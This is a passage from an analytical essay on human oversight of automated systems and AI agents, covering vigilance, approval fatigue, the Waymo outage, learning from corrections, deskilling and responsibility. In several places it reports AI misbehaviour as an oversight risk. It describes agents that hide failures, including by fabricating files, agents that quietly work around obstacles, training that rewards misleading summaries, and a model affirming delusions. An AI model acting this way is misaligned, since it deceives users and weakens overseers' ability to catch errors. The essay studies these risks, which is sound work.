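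People also can't monitor for long. In early experiments on vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

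A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An AI agent creates the same problem if it works around one obstacle after another without telling its user, who may learn of the trouble only when the agent runs out of workarounds.

When operators have to take over, it is usually because something out of the ordinary has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. But they may have lost some of their skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Companies that automate to save on staff are unlikely to want this expense.

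People can also strengthen the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, treats the variability of human behaviour as an asset without which few of the usual remedies would work. For example, an official who departs from her instructions and phones an airline may be the only one who finds out why a family missed its flight.

### Losing track of the situation

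Situation awareness is a person's current grasp of what a system is doing and what is happening around it. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators who ran the process by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. They needed to work out what the process was likely to do next, which takes longer than reading the instruments. An operator who answers an alarm has had no such preparation, and if he must act at once, he acts on very little information.

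*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) describes how the pilot of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985 and became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. The paper also cites studies in which drivers who used adaptive cruise control took longer to respond to hazards.

An AI agent can leave its user with even more to catch up on. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other agents. They write that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. According to research they cite, experienced developers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and by assuming that code is correct if it passes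 its tests. These shortcuts are sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

A good handover note from the agent would save the official a lot of reading. But if the agent misreads the travel data before passing her a claim, its note will probably contain the same mistake. She needs the original records as well as the note, and enough time to compare them.

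Knowing the subject seems to help people recover from errors. In its research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that subject experts succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, and that coding skill did not explain the difference. This is encouraging for a benefits agency, whose officials know benefits law and have no reason to know programming. The research doesn't show how long an expert would need to take over a task she had not been following, since these users had set the task themselves.

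### Accepting the machine's answer

A person who understands the situation may still accept an AI's wrong answer. This is called automation bias, and it appeared in the study of skin conditions described earlier, where the AI's wrong answers misled lay people. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop checking. The NTSB reviewed research on industrial and transport systems and reports that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails.

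Complacency can be a reasonable response to a reliable system. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 claims and each check takes a minute, an official who catches every error will spend nearly 17 hours checking claims for each one she finds. She has other work, and on a typical day her checks find nothing wrong. The few errors may still be serious enough to justify the time, but she won't learn that from her own experience.

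When Anthropic interviewed people about how they check Claude's work, the main difficulty for this group was a lack of expertise in the subject, rather than the time pressure Anthropic had expected. Interviewees gave 18 accounts of an error someone had missed, and half of the people who described one said it had changed how they work. The sample is small, and people can describe only the errors they eventually discovered, but the interviews suggest that giving a reviewer more time will achieve little if she can't judge the answer.

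Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can affect even a person who disagrees with the machine. Suppose an official would award a family £40 a week from a hardship fund if she decided on her own. If the system suggests £70, she may reject that figure as too high and settle on £60, believing she has used her own judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues say that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, but don't say how much more likely. Evidence on whether this harms decisions is mixed. In the diagnosis study that Kahn reported, doctors did best when they saw ChatGPT's answer first. If the AI is usually right, anchoring on its answer will raise people's average scores while making them less likely to catch its mistakes. An experiment can show how much anchoring weakens a human fallback only if it separates out the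 cases where the AI was wrong.

### Clicking yes

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many of these requests that they stop reading them closely. Users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of its permission requests, according to mvidmar (2026), who writes the newsletter *The AI Architect*. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans to a mode without these routine prompts.

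The 93 per cent figure is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it, since most requests are probably harmless. Suppose one request in 100 would do damage. A careful user who refuses that one, and six others because she prefers a different approach, approves 93 per cent. A tired user who refuses seven at random also approves 93 per cent, but has only a 7 per cent chance of refusing the damaging one.

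Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures that could tell these two users apart. An employer could record whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, whether they spend longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use them to judge staff. People who know they are being timed may also leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

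People would have a better chance of reading each request if they received fewer. An agency could require approval only for irreversible actions, as described earlier. This would reduce fatigue, but it would also give the official less to do, and the one request she receives in an afternoon might concern a claim she knows nothing about.

### When every car asks at once

Even an alert and well-informed person can deal with only one case at a time. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars sends its remote operators 100 requests an hour, and each takes two minutes. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 3.3 operators busy. If five are on duty and the requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 24 seconds.

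Now suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 400 cars need help at once. The five operators take 160 minutes to help them all, and the average car waits 79 minutes. To help every car within ten minutes, the company would need 80 operators. On an ordinary day they would be idle about 96 per cent of the time, which would leave them bored and out of practice, as Bainbridge described.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had coped fairly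 well at first. As the power cut continued into the evening, the requests overwhelmed the remote staff.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 of the taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. But Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, counts nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which could include several by the same car. People had to retrieve the cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation.

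Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city therefore had trouble reaching the people who were supposed to help when the cars could not operate on their own.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 200 in the example. If staffing was similar in December, Waymo fell behind even with more than four times as many people per car as in the example. The cars' signals typically take 150 to 250 milliseconds to reach the employees, so a faster network would not have helped much.

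The self-driving expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, but a traffic lane is not a safe place to wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith would count a car as highly automated only if it keeps driving safely or reaches a low-risk state while it waits for remote help. The same test is useful for benefits. If HMRC keeps paying a family while its claim is in the queue, a backlog costs some money but doesn't leave the family without food.

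Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars request human help. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, and the cars can then cross, without contacting anyone, intersections where the traffic lights are out. This is sensible because hundreds of cars were requesting help with much the same problem, and one person's decision could resolve it for all of them. It would be dangerous at an intersection where conditions were different, for example if a police officer was directing traffic.

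Many benefit claims can also become difficult at once, as they did when poor travel data led HMRC to suspend thousands of families' payments. Considering each claim separately would have taken officials months to clear the backlog. An official who recognised the common cause could have told the system to stop treating an unused travel booking as a sign of emigration. An agency therefore needs someone to look for patterns across claims as well as people to decide each one.

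A fast answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. Waymo and six other companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. All seven refused to tell him how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests for help the companies could handle.

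### Remedies for the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers and employers give the needs of overseers as much attention as the abilities of agents. Their paper collects remedies from research on automation and adds a few new ones. Some of these remedies have much more evidence than others, and the paper does not test how well they work together.

One remedy is for the official to record her own decision before she sees the system's. This prevents anchoring and shows auditors how often she changes her mind. It has some experimental support. The medical groups described earlier did well by combining independent diagnoses, and researchers have tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. The remedy also takes time, because the official has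 to do the whole task herself, so an agency could use it only for the claims that reach her.

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, which reduces interruptions. An official who sees one suspicious booking learns little, but if she sees 50 side by side she may notice that many of the families live in Northern Ireland and flew through Dublin. The drawback is that an early mistake can affect everything the agent does afterwards. After missing an error, some of the people Anthropic interviewed added an approval at each step instead of reviewing only at the end. Neither the interviews nor the paper compares the two methods, and the better choice probably depends on how easily the official can undo the work.

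An agency can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors. It could add known mistakes to one claim in 50 and remove them before they affect a family. An official who reviews 200 claims a day would see four planted errors a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days. If she caught 60 of them, the agency would know she catches about three quarters of errors of that kind, and could give her a break or more training if the rate fell. If the agency relied only on real errors, and these occurred in one claim in 1,000, it would need more than a year and a half to collect 80 cases.

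Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. That objection is weaker if officials know that the agency plants errors and are told afterwards which ones it planted. But at these rates officials would see 20 planted errors for every real one, and they might learn to recognise the planted ones. The method also tests only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. According to Sellen and Horvitz, airlines have long used a safer version, adding faults to flight simulators so that pilots can practise diagnosing them.

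Breaks and rotation limit fatigue, and experiments on vigilance support keeping periods of monitoring short. Uber required its operators to take a break after at most four and a half hours of driving, nine times the half-hour limit Bainbridge gives. A stricter rule might still have failed in Tempe, where the operator began watching her phone early in the trip. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car. It also installed a camera system that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect on attention.

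Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving. An official should not approve payment decisions if her bonus depends on how many claims she closes. Users of coding agents usually have this conflict, because they want the task finished and are the only people checking it. A second reviewer would remove the conflict, but few people would hire one for ordinary programming.

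The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They cite users' reports of flagging attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The difference between results and actions is a good reply, but the essay study is much weaker support because writing with a model is different from supervising an agent.

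Others argue that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that both are necessary, but note that a tired person may not read them and that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as it did for lay people in the skin study.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has yet shown this, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. On this view, it is also doubtful that training on users' preferences will produce well-aligned AI, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that discourage checking. But this reply doesn't address the possibility that an alert reviewer still makes worse decisions than the machine. The proposed remedies can keep an official attentive, but an agency would still have to test whether her attention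 improves the results.

### Active throughout or on call

Bainbridge pointed out the paradox that automation gives the operator a task only someone in continuous control of the process could do. Sellen and Horvitz, both at Microsoft, conclude from this that people should stay active in the work instead of supervising it, because they learn how a system behaves by using it. They suggest sometimes reversing the roles so that the AI monitors the person, as a spelling checker does. An official would then decide each claim herself, and the system would warn her if she was about to stop a payment for a child whose school had recently confirmed attendance.

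The strongest practical argument for partner design over a human fallback is that an official who has worked on a claim from the beginning doesn't need half an hour to understand it. But taking part doesn't protect her from automation bias. In the skin study, the AI misled participants who were making the diagnoses themselves. Sellen and Horvitz also concede that human control doesn't always improve results, and that machines may be more accurate at tasks such as diagnosis.

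Waymo's remote staff are an example of people on call. They answer specific questions rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the car decides whether to use the answer. This can work well for a question like whether a lane is closed, which a person may be able to answer from the camera images alone, but it works badly if the answer depends on what happened during the previous hour.

How much time people have matters as much as what they are asked to decide. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. She was much more optimistic about people who are not under time pressure, and wrote that they "can be impressive problem solvers". A benefit claim can usually wait a few days if the payments continue,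 so an official on call is a far better fallback than the operator in Tempe, who had 0.2 seconds after the alert.

An agency could combine the two by having officials decide some routine claims without the system, as well as the hard ones it refers to them. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators in industrial plants control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the official was right on 95 per cent of routine cases and the machine on 98 per cent, so giving her another 100 routine cases would lose three right decisions. If she fell out of practice and her accuracy on the 50 hard cases dropped from 85 to 60 per cent, the agency would lose 12.5 right decisions. The extra practice would be worthwhile if it prevented about a quarter of that decline.

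No experiment has established that figure for AI agents, and it would depend on the work. Practice on ordinary claims would keep the official familiar with the law, the records and the system's usual mistakes. But it would not give her situation awareness of a claim that an agent had worked on overnight, so she would still have to read that file from the beginning.

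## Who learns from whom?

When an official decides a claim herself, she stays in practice and the system can learn from her decision. Partner design is meant to let people improve the system by correcting it and get better at their own work by doing it with the system. Corrections do improve systems, at least in tasks where someone can tell a good action from a bad one. The evidence that people improve is more mixed, and how much they learn depends heavily on how they use the system.

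### Learning from corrections

The obvious way to teach a machine, training it to copy recordings of experts at work, goes wrong in tasks with many steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Experts seldom get into trouble, so the recordings seldom show how to get out of it. In one test, a program learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that played it expertly. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against one, because it had no example of what to do there.

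Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would meet. Over *T* steps, that suggests *T* × ε mistakes. But one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, where the copy makes more of them. In the worst case, the expected number is

*T*² × ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

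1. An expert does the task, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program tries the task itself and gets into trouble of its own making.
3. For each situation the program reached, the expert says what she would have done there.
4. The program trains again on all the examples so far and returns to step 2.

Mistakes then grow in proportion to *T*, not *T*², if the program can learn the expert's answers well and the expert could recover quickly from the program's mistakes. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, a program that copied a human driver kept falling off. Recording more laps didn't help, because they were all much alike. Trained with DAgger, the program almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

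The method helps less when one step has little effect on the next. In a handwriting test, where the program's reading of each letter only slightly influenced its reading of the next, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. A benefits agent that takes 40 steps to process a claim therefore has more to gain than a system that makes a single decision. If the agent wrongly assumes at step five that a family has emigrated, an official can show it how to recover at step six. Records of claims that officials handled correctly from the start would not include examples of how to recover from that mistake.

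In DAgger, the program stays in control while the person says what she would do. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that this can be unsafe and that people give worse answers when the machine doesn't respond to them. In their version, the person takes over when she thinks the program is in trouble, and the program learns from what she does. This method did better than both DAgger and plain copying in simulated and real driving. Another variant, ThriftyDAgger, has the robot ask for help when a situation looks new or the task seems likely to fail, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field.

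*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes clothes-folding robots that gained less and less from extra expert demonstrations but kept improving when people corrected their failures. The robot in *Training in Deployment* (2026) learns while it works from people who take control to correct it, and receives an updated program between attempts.

People's corrections are often flawed, however. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Every participant was also less efficient when taking over than when demonstrating the task. The researchers conclude that a robot should treat corrections as guidance rather than as the right answer.

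### Why hard cases teach so little

People can correct a system only on cases it has handled, and only when they notice the mistake. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims a year, ten of which involve a medical emergency at an airport. If the system confidently but wrongly stops payment on most of those ten and officials catch three of the mistakes, it gets three corrections about emergencies and perhaps thousands about missing documents.

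Developers can use a small number of human corrections to generate more. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes one method for doing this, called IntervenGen. An agency could similarly write 50 versions of the seizure claim with different illnesses, airlines and destinations. These would teach the system about illness at airports, but not about problems nobody has thought of.

Corrections are also ambiguous when there is no right answer. If one official gives the hardship money to the family about to lose its home and a colleague would have given it to the family with the sick child, the system receives contradictory lessons. After enough of these lessons, it will probably learn to do what most officials do. The agency would then have settled a conflict of values by following the majority of past decisions, though no one chose that policy.

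Some methods also learn from the absence of a correction. *Training in Deployment* mentions one, called MILE, that uses both the moments when people intervene and the moments when they don't. This makes sense while the person is watching, but if she has stopped paying attention, the system will still treat the lack of a correction as approval.

### When approval becomes the lesson

RLHF, the method that trains language models on people's ratings, often relies on comparisons. People choose between two answers, A and B, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choice:

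P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula accounts for whether an answer is right only when people notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, write that developers now also train models on material generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central. Most of this feedback records what people like at the time, which may not be good for them in the long run.

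Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper on overseers came up earlier, describe how this could go wrong with agents. An alert reviewer examines a plan and may reject it, while a tired one approves it if it reads well. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans make the next reviewer less careful, and her approvals become the next round of training data.

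The loop might start only once reviewers are tired often enough. Suppose an agent can justify stopping a payment in two ways. A short note says the family has emigrated, while a longer one adds that an unused booking is weak evidence. Alert officials approve 60 per cent of the short notes and 80 per cent of the long ones. Tired officials approve 95 and 85 per cent. If officials are tired in a share *t* of their reviews, the approval rates are

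- short note: 60 + 35*t*
- long note: 80 + 5*t*

Training on approvals favours the honest note until *t* reaches two thirds, and the misleading one after that. If short notes also make officials less attentive, *t* will keep rising.

Nobody has shown that this loop occurs. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and infer it from research on tired reviewers, flattering models and agents that conceal failures, for example by fabricating files. Each part is plausible, but the loop also requires developers to train on approvals without checking them against results. Developers can check code by running tests, but the risk is greater in work like benefits decisions, where an approval may be the only signal for months.

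Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against independent measures of how carefully people reviewed the work. For example, an agency that plants errors to test its reviewers could train its system only on approvals from sessions in which the official caught them. They also propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Using an AI's ratings instead of people's would avoid tired raters, but they expect this to weaken human feedback as a check on the system. An AI that learned to rate from people might also have picked up their tendency to overrate fluent answers.

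### Skill lost and skill kept

Colonoscopy has provided the most direct test of whether experts lose skill by working with AI. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

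The comparison was not randomised, and the patients changed as well as the doctors' experience with AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but other differences may remain. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. In a summary of 20 trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials may have overstated the benefit, because the doctors had already lost some skill when they were observed without AI.

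A later Norwegian trial found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
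|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. The gain that seems to remain after its removal almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a small lasting gain or loss.

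Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws its AI, but a human fallback has to take over while the system is still in daily use, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

The evidence remains thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

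### Learning a skill with AI

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The participants who used AI were not significantly faster, and they understood less. According to Anthropic's summary, they averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without AI. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check a machine's work. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and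 Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

Recordings of the participants' screens showed that they used the assistant in six ways:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
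| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. This supports partner design, but the groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered later. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which don't require them to think about what to ask.

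*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger study, also found differences between groups of users. It followed 10,419 members of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. The paper attributes this to the contests' ban on AI, which selects for people who use it to practise rather than to avoid practice. Users chose how to use AI, so it may not have caused the difference in improvement.

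Design may therefore matter as much as access. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), about an open-source programming scheme, cites a 2025 paper by Bastani and colleagues on high school mathematics. According to that paper's title, generative AI "without guardrails" can harm learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback on their own thinking led them to hand less of it over to an AI assistant. This should help people keep their skills, but doesn't guarantee it. A benefits system could similarly ask a new official to interpret the travel record before showing its own interpretation.

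### When people adopt the machine's judgement

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They reserve the term "disempowerment" for cases where a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't her own, or acts against her values. For instance, someone who wants to protect a forest might send the planners an AI-written letter that doesn't express her view.

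They had Claude examine 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Because a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, they mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower the user. These fell into three types, each rated from none to severe:

- Distorted beliefs: at the severe level, the AI confirms a delusion or presents invented information.
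- Distorted value judgements: the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI.
- Distorted actions: the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, however, there would be 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. The AI distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already thought, and less often by making things up.

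The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because people who regret something later may never return to tell the AI. The ratings are also approximate. Claude's were within one level of a human rater's over 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

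In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of each type received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs also received a higher share, but those in which users had acted against their values received a much lower one. People seem to object when they regret what they did, but not when they believe something false, because they can't tell that it's false.

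This supports one part of the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, because it shows that people may approve of answers that weaken their judgement. Another test supports the loop less. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and then used a preference model of the kind used in training to pick the best. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the full set. Training on its scores would therefore do little to make such answers more or less common.

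The same thing could happen with a hard decision. Willa might ask an AI whether the money matters more than her children's bond, and take its firm answer as her own view. An official might do the same when deciding which family deserves the hardship money. If the agency then trained the system on her decision, the system would be learning from its own opinion, recorded as hers.

### The fallback's dilemma

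A person who serves as the fallback needs practice, but she gets less of it when the system works well. Her corrections reduce it further, because she sees fewer claims of each kind the system learns to handle.

Suppose an agency with 50 officials receives 100,000 claims a year and its AI system refers 10 per cent of them to the officials. Each official decides 200 a year, about four a week. If the system improves until it refers only 1 per cent, each official decides 20. The agency could preserve its officials' skill by reducing the staff to five, who would still decide 200 each. But if bad travel data then made 5,000 claims difficult at once, each of the five would have 1,000 to decide. The agency would also have trouble replacing them, because new officials used to learn on the routine claims that the system now handles.

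Partner design might avoid this by keeping officials active in ordinary work. The programmers who asked about concepts give some reason for optimism, but the Polish doctors may have lost skill even though they still did every examination themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, whatever the design.

Existing research can't settle the matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled experiments can measure learning but not on the scale at which people now use AI, while companies' usage records have the scale but don't show what anyone learned. A large benefits agency could fill the gap by randomly assigning its offices to four arrangements for at least three years:

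- Officials work on every claim with the system.
- The system decides alone and refers hard claims to officials.
- The system does the same, but officials also decide some claims each week without it.
- Officials work without the system.

Every six months, officials in all four groups would decide the same set of new claims without AI, including some rare ones and some that an agent had left half finished. They would take the test during an ordinary working week, because the Norwegian results suggest that a break from AI could hide a loss of skill. The study should track new recruits separately, as they may never have learned to work alone. To detect a fall in accuracy from 85 to 75 per cent, the agency would need about 250 test decisions per group, and more if officials in the same office tend to make the same mistakes.

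At the same time, the agency could test what the system learns from officials. It would train one copy on every approval and another only on approvals from officials who caught planted errors, then compare how often each copy misled a rested reviewer. A difference would be the first direct evidence of the approval loop.

If officials who work on every claim with the system keep their skill while those on call lose it, partner design has an advantage. The agency would still have to check that their joint decisions are no worse than the system's own. If both groups lose skill equally, working alongside the system is not enough practice, and the agency would have to pay officials to decide some claims without it.

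## Who should answer for a hard decision?

An agency that owns a capable AI system can have two reasons for still paying officials to decide claims. An official may judge better than the system, perhaps because she has phoned the family. Or she may have standing, meaning that the decision is hers to make and the family can ask her to answer for it. A retired judge watching a trial may know the law better than the presiding judge, but she has no standing to pass sentence.

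Once a machine judges better than people do, accuracy is no longer a reason to leave hard decisions to people. Standing to answer for a decision doesn't depend on accuracy, so it could still justify leaving an official to choose between the two families who need the hardship fund. But ministers, agency heads and companies can also answer for decisions they never saw. Anyone arguing from standing therefore has to show why a person should take part in the individual decision.

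### Responsibility gaps

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. When a manufacturer supplies an operating manual that describes what a machine will do, control passes to the operator, and responsibility passes with it.

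A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to how people move through an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Learning by trial and error also requires errors, so a better programmer could not have removed them all. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

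Blaming the machine would not close the gap, because punishment doesn't make a machine suffer and retraining only repairs it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* lists the philosopher Robert Sparrow among those who raised the same problem about autonomous weapons.

A human fallback seems to close the gap in responsibility, since the official who makes the decision also takes responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this for another of his examples, a system that looks for cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he writes, nobody would need the machine. His objection is weaker for a benefits agency, which already employs experts and could keep them.

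The weakness of Matthias's argument is that it mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as the same thing. Some legal rules make an organisation pay for harm even if nobody was at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that such rules require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge and intention. Suppose a system wrongly stops 1,000 payments a year and the law makes the agency pay each family £1,000. The agency would pay £1 million a year, so it would have a good reason to spend £400,000 on a change that prevents half of the errors, even if no official had looked at any of the claims.

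Matthias himself grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings. The same reasoning applies to an agency head who uses a system knowing that it will make mistakes she can't predict. In practice there may be too many responsible people instead of too few. The developer, the manager who set the officials' caseload and the minister who demanded savings may all have contributed to a wrong decision, and each can blame the others.

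Compensation doesn't give a family someone to resent, so part of the gap remains. But people already live with accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias writes that if a technician on Earth loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, society bears the loss and blames no one. Putting an official in the process just to have someone to blame would make her responsible for something she doesn't control, which violates the principle Matthias began with.

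### Meaningful human control

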